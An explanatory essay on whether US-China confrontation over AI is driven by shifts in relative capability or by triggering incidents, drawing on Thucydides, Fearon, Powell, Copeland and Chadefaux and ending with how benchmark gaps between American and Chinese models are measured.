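# Great-Power Confrontation over AI: Shifts in Capability and Triggering Incidents as Causes

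## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

Great-power confrontation over artificial intelligence is hostile action between leading states over control of AI or the advantage it brings. At present the term refers almost entirely to the United States and China. There are two competing explanations for such confrontation. One is that states clash because their relative capability is changing and one of them fears that the other will overtake it. The other is that particular events, such as a cyberattack, the exposure of a spy or the release of a model with alarming abilities, set off confrontation in a rivalry that would otherwise have stayed manageable. The difference matters in practice because a hotline between capitals can help contain an incident but does little about a fear of falling behind.

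News reports from 2026 leave open whether alarm over AI came from a changing balance of capability or from particular events. That spring the American company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model so capable of breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from general release. On the eve of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the Los Angeles Times reported that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the newspaper that the Trump administration had shown little interest in such talks until a few weeks earlier. On this account, an event prompted the discussions. By September, the news had shifted to the balance of capability. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as rapidly catching up, and quoted Samm Sacks of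 Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile".

An explanation based on a shift in capability has to specify which side feared losing ground. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists to the point of despair, and that some at China's top laboratories had said they might never catch up. Two months later Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, took third place in a global ranking. By mid-September newer models had pushed it down to ninth. Within half a year, each side could find reasons to think it was falling behind.

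### Governments, companies and chips

Companies, rather than governments, build the leading models in both countries. In the United States, a handful of companies do this work, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. In China, the developers are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. A product launch in California can therefore alarm officials in Beijing even though the US government had no part in the decision.

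All these companies need compute, the processing power to train and run models. Compute depends on specialised chips, and the best-known designer of these is the American company Nvidia. US-led restrictions keep the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Washington licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processor. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) China, in turn, can restrict exports of minerals that electronics manufacturers need. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Beijing had only suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to end in late November 2026.

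### Thucydides and the truest cause

Thucydides drew this distinction between two kinds of cause in *The War of the Peloponnesians and the Athenians*. He began his explanation of the war of 431 BC with the complaints that Athens and Sparta made against each other, so that nobody would later have to ask how so great a war arose. He then named what he considered "the truest cause, though the one least openly stated": Athens was becoming powerful, and the Spartans' fear of this forced them into war.

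The strength of Thucydides' claim depends on the translation. In Richard Crawley's version, *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914), the growth of Athens and the alarm it caused "made war inevitable". That rules out the possibility that a different government would have decided otherwise, while a wording in which fear only put strong pressure on the government would not. The Strategy Bridge's *Revisiting Thucydides' Explanation of the Peloponnesian War* (2016) objects to the stronger claim as too deterministic and offers a rival motive: Sparta may have feared that Athens, by promoting democracy abroad, would incite Sparta's own slave population to revolt. Sparta would still have been afraid of Athens, but because of its influence rather than its growing strength. The essay also says Thucydides admitted he could not identify the immediate cause. This is a misreading, since in Crawley's version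 he lists the complaints so that no one need ask what the immediate cause was.

If people seldom state the truest cause of a war, it is hard to show that it moved them. The last and decisive speech in the Spartan debate on war came from an official named Sthenelaidas, who closed by urging the Spartans not to let the Athenians become greater. The historian G. E. M. de Ste. Croix read this appeal as a return to the truest cause. Heath, in *Thucydides 1.23.5-6*, argues that Sthenelaidas instead rests his case for war entirely on grievances, citing the wrongs Athens had done to Sparta's allies and the duty to defend and avenge those allies.

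In the case of AI, American leaders state the structural motive openly. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Such statements make the motive easier to document, but they don't prove it is the real one, since a race with China is also a convenient argument for anyone who opposes regulation at home.

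Modern scholars distinguish between underlying and proximate causes. An *underlying cause* is a condition, usually developed over years, that makes a conflict possible or likely. A *proximate cause* is the event or decision shortly before the conflict that explains why it began when it did. Writers often express the same idea as a powder keg and a spark, or as a window of opportunity. Goertz and Levy (2005), in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, trace the window metaphor to space flight, where engineers can launch only while the planets are aligned. An open window is necessary for a launch but not sufficient to cause one.

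### Shifts, triggers and levels of confrontation

A *structural shift* is a lasting change, actual or expected, in the relative capability of two states. Expected changes count because a government can act on a forecast, even a wrong one. A *trigger* is a datable event after which a confrontation begins or sharply worsens, so an alarming event is not automatically a trigger. For example, the first known diplomatic effect of Mythos was a conversation about an emergency channel, and in September the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

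Confrontation has four levels. The lowest is economic coercion, such as export bans and punitive tariffs. The next is sabotage (covert damage, including by cyberattack), followed by military crisis, in which governments threaten or move forces, and finally war. An explanation that fits one level may fail at another. For example, Washington's chip curbs are economic coercion, and a good explanation of why officials impose them is little help in judging whether anyone would bomb a data centre.

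People often confuse preventive and preemptive attacks. A state makes a *preventive attack* now because it expects to be weaker later, and a *preemptive attack* because it believes the other side is about to strike. Destroying a rival's computing facilities to stop it from pulling ahead over the next three years would be preventive, while disabling its cyber units on a warning that they will attack tonight would be preemptive. The preventive motive belongs to the structural explanation and rests on a commitment problem, which is a state's inability to bind itself not to use greater power once it has it. A preemptive attack requires a warning, true or false, so it usually results from an event.

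Two states can also end up in a confrontation that neither wants. In a *security dilemma*, one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, and the other responds in kind because no higher authority can vouch for either side's intentions. Chip controls fit this pattern, since Washington defends them as protection and Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Sullivan's explanation was that Beijing sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

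Americans are also suspicious of China. China says it cares mainly about using AI across its economy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described how hard Americans in the field find it to believe that China is not also pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Some wonder whether the talk of applications hides a secret programme. Amid such suspicion, even an offer of restraint can look like a tactic.

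### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations make different predictions about when confrontation starts, what effect incidents have in calm periods, and what happens after governments settle an incident. A third view combines the two, with shifts in capability determining how governments interpret an incident.

| | Structure drives confrontation | Triggers drive confrontation | Structure determines how an event is read |
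|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Follows changes in the balance, actual or expected | Follows events | Follows events, but only while a government fears for its position |
| A similar incident in a calm period | Governments ignore it | Governments react much as they would at any other time | Governments ignore it |
| After governments settle the incident | The dispute continues over something else | The confrontation ends | This confrontation eases, and the next incident can start another |

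Research on rivalry between states gives the third position some support. *Strategic Rivalries, Protracted Conflict, and Crisis Escalation* (Colaresi and Thompson, 2002) describes that research as resting on a simple idea, that conflict inside a rivalry works differently from conflict outside it. The quarrel over distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model to imitate an expensive one, shows how this might apply to AI. In April 2026 a White House office accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, though it did not accuse Beijing of approving the practice. If a French start-up had done the same thing, Washington would probably have left the matter to the companies' lawyers.

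The third position is easy to confuse with the structural one because, under both, governments don't escalate over incidents in calm times. The two differ on what happens in tense times if no incident occurs. Under the structural view, the confrontation happens anyway, on some other pretext, whereas under the third it doesn't happen, or at least not then.

Each prediction is harder to check than the table suggests. In a year as eventful as 2026, some event comes a few days before almost every government decision, so timing alone is weak evidence that an incident caused one. The balance of capability also shifts constantly, so a researcher who chooses the measure afterwards can find a shift to match any decision. Incidents that governments ignored would be the best evidence against the trigger explanation, but they are poorly documented because few people write about crises that did not happen.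 A researcher who starts from known confrontations will miss them.

Events in autumn 2026 partly tested the prediction about settlement. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a new channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Within days Washington moved to tighten its chip restrictions, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that they held hands and hugged briefly, but that quarrels over chips remained unresolved. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new curbs among the tests facing the détente.

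The chip dispute's outlasting the agreement is only weak evidence for the structural explanation. The agreement dealt with incidents and did not cover chips, so there was no reason for it to end the chip dispute. Officials in Beijing also blamed the new curbs on divisions within the Trump administration, which is a third explanation, based on domestic politics.

### The counterfactual test

Since timing alone cannot show which explanation is right, scholars ask whether the decision would have happened without the event, and whether it would have happened without the shift. If it required the shift but not the event, structure explains it. If it required the event but not the shift, the trigger explains it. If it required both, the third position is right. If it would still have happened with either one removed, it had several sufficient causes, or a cause that nobody has identified yet.

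The underlying claim is that if X had not occurred, Y would not have occurred, which Goertz and Levy call a necessary condition counterfactual. Researchers on great-power conflict have few cases and many variables, and Fearon (1991) points out in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that analysts in this position have to resort to counterfactual argument. He adds that regressions on non-experimental data also depend on counterfactual assumptions.

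The test works best when the analyst changes as little of history as possible. Goertz and Levy give the example of the American election of 2000. Imagining Al Gore as president requires changing almost nothing, and the analyst can then ask whether he would have pursued a different policy towards Iraq. Even this small change brings others, since a different president has different advisers and answers to different voters.

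This rule makes events much easier to test than shifts. The November chip curbs came in the same weeks that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy. (China's foreign ministry called the spying accusation groundless.) We can test whether the scandal contributed to the curbs by imagining that one newspaper story never ran and keeping everything else the same. Testing whether China's progress contributed requires imagining Chinese developers several years further behind, which would change a decade of investment, engineering and American policy. The second test is so much looser that its result deserves less trust.

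Careful scholars can also apply the same test and disagree. Some find it nearly impossible to imagine any of Mikhail Gorbachev's competitors for the Soviet leadership undertaking his reforms, while others maintain that a Soviet Union in such steep decline would most likely have sought to end the Cold War peacefully even under old-school leaders. Historians have argued in the same way about July 1914 and the assassination that preceded the First World War. Such disagreements arise partly because "would it have happened?" has more than two answers. Without the event, the decision might have come two years later or in a milder form, so a useful test specifies the decision, its date and its level of confrontation in advance.

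The counterfactual test has two further logical limits. If several causes were each sufficient, removing any one of them changes nothing, so the test wrongly rules them all out as causes. It also picks out necessary conditions that are too trivial to be informative, such as the existence of computers, without which there would be no confrontation over AI. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, also warns of "counterfactuals of convenience", which writers construct to support a conclusion they already favour, and calls for rules for judging counterfactuals.

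With AI, the triggering incident and the shift in capability can be the same event. An assassination does not change how many divisions an army can field, but the release of a new model changes or reveals where each country stands. If we remove Mythos from 2026, we remove the alarm of that spring, but also part of the American lead that Chinese engineers despaired of matching. The test works better on incidents that leave capability unchanged, such as a spy scandal or a laboratory accident. For a model release, the best evidence is probably what officials had written beforehand, and whether they had already drafted the measure they later took.

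## Why a shift in relative power can lead to conflict

Thucydides thought it obvious that Athens's growing power would frighten Sparta into war. Modern theorists find this puzzling, because war destroys things the two sides could have divided between them. If both governments can roughly foresee how a war would end, they could agree on that outcome now and avoid the losses of fighting, so a theory of war has to explain why they don't. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, date this approach to the mid-1990s and report that in widely used textbooks it has since replaced the older view that states simply seek victory.

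### The bargain both sides should prefer

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) contains the standard statement of the puzzle of why states fight when both could do better by settling. In its example, two players have to divide $100. They can agree on a split or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each player, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

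The same holds for states. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1, A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost them cA and cB respectively. Both states would then do better with any division that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB than with war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and it widens as the costs of war rise. A government may expect to gain from a war and still do better by settling.

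This result needs three assumptions: there is one true probability of victory, leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake, and the states can divide whatever they are disputing. The last looks the most doubtful, since some prizes, such as a throne, can't be split. Fearon replies that states can pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, or trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further, arguing that even when a prize can't be divided, the two sides could avoid the destruction of war by holding a lottery with the same odds. However, the loser might refuse to honour the result.

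According to Fearon, rational governments can still go to war for two reasons. One is private information. If each player in the $100 game is sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can trust what the other says. The second reason is the commitment problem, Fearon's term for any case in which both sides prefer a deal to war but at least one would have an incentive to break it.

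Powell argues that scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. Throughout the 1930s, British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and their early concessions look like attempts to find out. Yet they became more willing to fight as they grew more certain of his aims. If misunderstanding had been the only problem, learning more should have made war less likely. Better information about a rival's AI models can also correct a mistaken fear, but it won't remove a justified one.

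### How an expected shift breaks the bargain

Suppose two states agree on which of them is stronger today and on how that will change. The rising state asks the declining one not to attack and promises it a generous share for years to come. But once the rising state is stronger, it can demand better terms, and the declining state will have to accept them. No court or police force can make the rising state keep its promise, so the declining state has no reason to rely on that promise, even if it is sincere.

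On this account, a declining state can have reason to fight even if it does not expect to be attacked. In Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later. His example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Nobody thought Iraq would invade the United States even if it went on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but control of so much oil would have given it great leverage. The declining state also has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give way, it would keep its bargaining power and have no need to fight now. But the rising state knows that the declining state will prefer to give way when the time comes.

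Fearon models this to work out when the decliner attacks. The disputed good is worth 1 in every period, forever. Both states value a benefit next period at δ times the same benefit now, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1, so holding the whole good forever is worth 1/(1 − δ). In each period the riser demands a share, and the decliner accepts or fights. The winner of a war keeps the entire good from then on. The riser would win with probability p1 now and a higher probability p2 from the next period onwards. War reduces the decliner's payoff by a one-off amount c.

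If the decliner fights now, it can expect

W1 = (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c

If it waits and fights after the shift, it can expect

W2 = (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c

After the shift, the riser will demand as much as it can without provoking a war. The decliner will then get terms worth exactly W2, so that is all it can count on from the next period. Today the riser can hand over the whole good, worth 1, but no more than that. The best peace it can offer is therefore worth

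1 + δ·W2

The decliner attacks if W1 is larger than this. Writing out W1 and W2, multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and cancelling gives the condition in Fearon's article:

δ·p2 − p1 > (1 − δ)²·c

The formula needs a qualification that Fearon does not spell out. If W2 is negative, the decliner would rather surrender the good than fight for it later, so the riser can take all of it. Peace is then worth 1 to the decliner, the value of holding the good today, so an attack also requires W1 to be greater than 1.

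With δ = 0.9 the whole good for ever is worth 10, which makes the arithmetic easy:

| Riser's chance of winning, now → later | Cost of war to the decliner | Value of war now | Value of the best peace | Does the decliner attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 → 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | Yes |
| 0.5 → 0.55 | 2 | 3 | 3.25 | No |
| 0.1 → 0.3 | 2 | 7 | 5.5 | Yes |
| 0.4 → 0.6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| 0.4 → 0.6 | 7 | −1 | 1 | No |

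In the first row, the decliner has a 60 per cent chance of winning a good worth 10, at a cost of 2, so war now is worth 4. War later would be worth only 2, and peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. To match the value of war now, the riser would have to hand over 2.2 units of the good today, but only one unit exists. In the second row, three-quarters of a unit is enough, so the two sides can settle.

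In the last two rows, the shift is the same as in the first and Fearon's inequality still holds, but the decliner stays at peace because war would now destroy too much value. A cost of 7 means that fighting would destroy as much value as a state would get from holding the entire good for seven periods, without discounting.

The speed of a shift matters as much as its size. If the riser's chance of winning climbs from 0.4 to 0.6 in four steps of 0.05 instead of one jump, with the cost of war at 2, the decliner no longer attacks. The value of war to the decliner falls gradually, from 4 to 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2, and the riser can match it at every step by conceding between 0.7 and 0.85 of the good. A "period" in the model is in effect the time it takes to strike a new bargain, so whether a shift counts as fast depends on diplomacy as well as technology.

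An attack depends on the expected change in the chance of victory, not on the lead itself. If p1 and p2 are equal, the left side of the condition is negative, and the decliner never attacks, whether the two states are level or one is far ahead. In the third row, a state with a 90 per cent chance of victory attacks because it expects that chance to drop to 70 per cent. The number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones is therefore little help in judging the danger unless we also know how fast the gap is changing. Even then, nobody knows how to convert a lead in AI into p1 and p2, which are chances of winning a war.

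### When shifts are too large for a bargain

Fearon's condition is a special case of a broader one that Powell identifies. In Powell's account, bargaining breaks down when the share one side can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides save by not fighting. He finds the same pattern in models of coups and civil wars.

In Powell's model of preventive war, fighting destroys a fraction d of the disputed good. If both states are very patient, the declining state attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If war would destroy a tenth of the good, an increase of a little over 11 percentage points leads the declining state to attack. If war would destroy a quarter, the increase must exceed 33 points. If it would destroy half or more, no increase is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100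 points. This is a strong reason to expect two nuclear-armed states to avoid all-out war, though less destructive hostile acts, such as sabotage, may still be worthwhile.

Powell also lets the decliner propose the terms, whereas Fearon lets the riser make every demand and so keep everything that peace saves. This change alone can reverse the result in the first row of the table. If war would cost the riser 2 as well, the riser could expect 6 − 2 = 4 from fighting after the shift, so the decliner could offer it terms worth 4 and keep the other 6. Peace today is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 to the decliner, more than the 4 it expects from war. Real negotiations presumably fall somewhere between the two versions, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism but do not give a threshold for Washington and Beijing.

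A shift in power can also lead to a preemptive attack. When striking first improves a state's odds of winning, a state that keeps negotiating shifts power to its rival by giving it the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that this alone starts wars. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but he does not find them reasoning that one side would always want to attack regardless of what the diplomats agreed. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range, which makes other problems harder to solve.

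Bargaining is also harder when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared that Stalin would use the advantage to press for more. Advanced chips are also a source of power, since a country that obtains them through a trade deal can use them to build AI that improves its position in the next negotiation. Powell's analysis suggests that the two sides can still avoid conflict by adjusting their bargain as they go, as long as each concession changes the balance only a little. The danger comes when a single concession changes it a lot, as when a strategic mountain pass changes hands. States can reduce this danger by trading chips in small batches, unless a particular quantity is enough to make some decisive new system possible.

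Powell describes another route to war that does not require a shift in the balance of power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely but find the permanent expense harder to bear than a war. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower wrote that if the United States had to maintain its deterrent against the Soviet Union forever, the cost might drive it to war or to some form of dictatorship. The United States did not attack, so the letter shows only that a leader took the argument seriously.

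The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about how much the preventive motive explains. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing strength, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that the fear made them more willing to take risks in a crisis that had other causes. This is close to the view that a shift in power determines how governments respond to an event.

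Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) also object that existing versions of the commitment problem fail to explain how wars end. If a state fights because it cannot trust its rival's future conduct, it should still distrust the rival after a month or a year of fighting, unless one side has destroyed the other. The objection is especially strong for limited attacks, because a strike that sets a rival's programme back by two years leaves the attacker facing the same shift two years later, probably with an angrier opponent.

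The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two reasons to a race for superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more important one. Applying them this way makes sense because a state that expected its rival's AI to bring overwhelming power would foresee a very large and very fast shift in relative power. The argument depends entirely on whether governments do expect that.

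### Which side starts the fight

In Fearon's model the declining state attacks, while the rising state has good reason to wait. An older theory, power transition theory, attributes war to the rising state. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set it out in 1958, arguing that the strongest state builds an international order that suits itself and its friends. According to the summary in *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011), industrialisation then changes the distribution of power faster than the order can adapt. A country that developed outside the order comes to feel that it has less influence than its strength warrants. War is most likely when this dissatisfied country catches up with the strongest state, because before then it would lose.

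In Organski's theory, unlike Fearon's, the danger of war depends on whether the rising state is dissatisfied and how close it is to parity with the leader. A rising state content with the existing rules is not dangerous even if it overtakes the leader. In Fearon's model, a shift can cause war whatever the balance of power. Organski's theory has difficulty explaining why a rising state would fight near parity, since a state whose position improves every year should prefer to wait until it is well ahead and can get what it wants without fighting. Fearon's work on private information suggests one possible explanation, which is that a rising state might seek a fight to prove that it is stronger than others realise, but this applies only when others underestimate it.

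In *The Origins of Major War*, Dale Copeland takes the opposite view to Organski and expects the dominant state to start the conflict when it sees itself declining. He argues that how far the state will go depends on how large its military advantage is now, how far it will decline if it does nothing forceful, and how likely that decline is. In order of increasing severity, its options are to reassure the rival, do nothing, deter the rival, provoke a crisis, or start a war.

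Copeland adds three considerations that push the state up or down this scale: whether a hard line would halt the decline, how likely a hard line is to bring on a major war by accident, and how likely the riser is to attack later if the leader lets it grow. Fearon's decliner need not fear a later attack. A leader might therefore see its decline coming and still choose a mild response, because the harsher ones wouldn't work or would be too dangerous. This makes Copeland's theory more useful than a simple prediction of war for understanding the lower levels of confrontation. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because an analyst can usually find one of its six factors that accounts for whatever the leader did.

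Sparta in 431 BC seems to fit Copeland's theory better than Organski's, because in Thucydides' account the established power acted out of fear. Applied to AI, Organski's theory implies that conflict is most likely when China approaches parity with the United States, and only if Beijing is dissatisfied with its place in the international order. Under Copeland's theory, the danger comes when Washington becomes convinced it is about to lose its lead, which can happen while the lead is still large. Researchers have tried to determine statistically which pattern is more common among past wars.

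Both theories also assume that everyone knows which state is rising. In 2026 the United States and China each had reasons to think it was falling behind. If both believe this, both have the motive that Fearon and Copeland describe. Fearon's model cannot represent this case because it assumes that both states agree on the current balance of power and how it will change.

### Giving up some of the power

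Chadefaux challenges the argument at its weakest point by asking why a rising state doesn't give up some of its future strength, if that strength is the problem. A promise to behave well is not credible because the state will be strong enough to break it. Scrapping new battleships avoids this problem because the state no longer has them to use. Chadefaux adds this option to the standard model by letting the two states bargain over the military resources that determine who would win, as well as the disputed territory. In that model, war never happens, however large or rapid the coming shift in power.

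In the first row of the table, if the riser does not limit its growth, its chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the decliner attacks. If the riser instead limits itself to 0.46, a later war would be worth 3.4 to the decliner. The best peace the decliner can get is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.4 = 4.06, just above the 4 it expects from war now. The riser gives up the good today and most of its future growth in power, but this peace is still worth nearly 6 to it, compared with 2 from being attacked if war costs it as much as it costs the decliner.

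Governments have made bargains of this kind. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul held his navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's so as not to provoke an attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded by treaty in 1951, put French and German production of coal and steel, both essential to war, under a common authority. Such bargains don't always last. Japan attacked the United States nineteen years after signing the naval treaty. Chadefaux believes there were many more cases, because states often hold back quietly, without a treaty. He may be right, but if no one had to negotiate to keep the peace, that peace is weak evidence for any particular theory of why it held.

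Chadefaux also describes where the remedy fails. A state cannot easily hand over knowledge, experience or morale. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, arrive all at once, so a state cannot offer a partial concession. Money pays for both welfare and arms, and Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economy simply to reassure its neighbours. A state that weakens itself to satisfy one rival is also weaker against every other. Concessions can also provoke opposition at home. In 1930 an attacker tried to assassinate the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he outraged the army and the political right by signing a further naval agreement.

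Most of these limits also apply to software, though Chadefaux does not discuss it. Inspectors can watch a shipyard scrap a battleship, but a trained AI model is a file, and a government that deletes one copy cannot prove that it has kept no others. The engineers who built the model will also remember how they did it. If new abilities appear suddenly in a new model, the rising state may have to choose between withholding the whole system and keeping it, with no smaller concession available.

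His answer to the problem of knowledge is more encouraging. He argues that skill and doctrine mostly multiply the value of material resources and cannot replace them, so a state with an advantage in skill can offset it by reducing its material strength. In AI the main material resource is compute. Only a few companies make the chips, and inspectors could count them much as they once counted ships. A limit on chips would become less effective over time, since developers learn to do more with the same hardware, and the two governments would have to renegotiate it repeatedly. The objection about money also applies here, because the same chips run software for hospitals and banks, and a country that gives up compute would lose income as well as power.

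A state that leads in AI and fears provoking its rivals could, in principle, narrow the gap by sharing its models. In the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory similarly let its rivals gain some too, to reduce their reason to attack. Unlike land or ships, a model can be copied, so the leader would still have what it shared. But few governments would want to share a system that can break into computers.

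### Investments a rival can see

Governments often choose the shifts in power that the models of Fearon and Powell treat as given. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises a paper he wrote with Alexandre Debs on this difference. They accept that fast economic growth from outside causes could be enough to bring on a preventive war, but say that growth rarely shifts power that much or that quickly. Most large, rapid shifts come from military investment. If a rival can see a state's decision to invest, it will attack before the investment makes that state stronger. The state knows this and doesn't invest, so peace holds.

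Using the numbers from the first row again, suppose the riser can choose whether to build, at no cost, the weapon that raises its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6. If it doesn't build, it can demand 0.6 of the good in every period, worth 6 in all. If it builds openly, the decliner attacks and the riser gets only 2, so it won't build openly. If it can keep the weapon secret until it is ready, it gets 0.6 in the first period and 0.8 in every later one, worth 7.8 in all, so it has an incentive to build.

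If the rival always trusted appearances, the other state would have good reason to build in secret, so the rival will sometimes act on suspicion. It may then attack a government that has built nothing but cannot prove it. On Debs and Monteiro's account, preventive war over an investment requires this uncertainty about whether the other state has invested. Fearon's mechanism can lead to war even when both sides know everything. The two claims are compatible because being able to see a shift helps prevent war only if the state behind it can still call it off.

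AI falls between the two cases. Because the developers are private companies, American or Chinese progress may look to a rival government like economic growth that no threat can stop. Yet each government could restrict its companies, and from abroad a decision not to restrict them can look like a decision to race. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a satellite image doesn't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a more powerful model. For the same reason, if China has no secret AGI programme, Beijing has no easy way to dispel the American suspicion that it does.

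## How an AI lead is measured

A government that fears being overtaken needs to measure its lead or lag, but published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI differed widely in 2026. On 5 October Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, put the best Chinese models 3 per cent behind their American rivals, down from about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. In May CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leading American models by about eight months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had lagged by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by Tech Jack Solutions, reported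 that the gap had "effectively closed". By late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* was reporting that the lag might grow to nine months.

Estimates of the lead disagree partly because they use different units. A percentage compares two countries' scores on the same day, while a lag in months is the time between the dates they reached the same score. A gap of 3 per cent could amount to one month or ten, depending on how fast scores are rising.

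### What a 3 per cent gap means

Lea's figure comes from LiveBench, a benchmark (standard test) made up of questions, puzzles and exercises. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on it, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The 2.3-point difference is 2.8 per cent of the leader's score, which rounds to 3 per cent.

The gap between the two scores looks larger if we count failures. Out of 100 points, Anthropic's model missed 16.6 and DeepSeek's missed 18.9, so the Chinese model made about 14 per cent more errors. Error counts are more useful to someone who leaves a model to do a long job unsupervised. If a job took ten steps of this difficulty and one failure spoiled it, the American model would finish about 16 per cent of such jobs and the Chinese model about 12 per cent.

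Percentage gaps also shrink when a test becomes too easy for both sides, which testers call saturation. Suppose that the leader always has three times the follower's odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The lead is then the same in every row of this table, and only the models' general level rises:

| Follower's score | Leader's score | Gap as a share of the leader's score | Extra errors by the follower |
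|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 75 | 33% | 100% |
| 75 | 90 | 17% | 150% |
| 90 | 96.4 | 7% | 180% |
| 96.4 | 98.8 | 2% | 193% |

The follower appears to have almost caught up in the third column, but to be falling further behind in the last.

However, saturation can't explain all of the fall that Lea reported. The leader's odds of success on LiveBench were only 1.17 times the follower's. A lead that small would have produced a percentage gap near 15 per cent only if both models had failed almost every task, and leading models in early 2026 did far better than that. Unless the test itself changed, Chinese developers gained ground on it. They did so with a few models, since only three of the top 15 were Chinese.

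The choice of test matters even more than the arithmetic. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through the same nine benchmarks, and for this one pair of models the percentage gap ranges from nothing to more than half:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6% |
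| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 74% | 9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 42% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (breaking into systems) | 71% | 32% | 55% |

Someone could cite the first three rows to show that China had caught up, or the last three to show that it had not.

### Turning scores into a single scale

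To combine results like these, CAISI borrowed a technique from educational testing called *item response theory*. Examiners use it to work out both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats AI models as the students and individual tasks as the questions. In its version, model i has a capability θi, task j has a difficulty δj, and the model's chance of solving the task is

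p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − δj))

The formula gives a model a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's capability. A computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of passes and failures. Easy questions add little to the measured difference between two strong models, because the formula gives both a high chance of passing. Saturated tests therefore distort the comparison less than they do in a simple average.

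CAISI scales its scores so that 200 points correspond to three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means that its odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high. To convert this lead into months, CAISI looked for the American model that performed at V4 Pro's level. It was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

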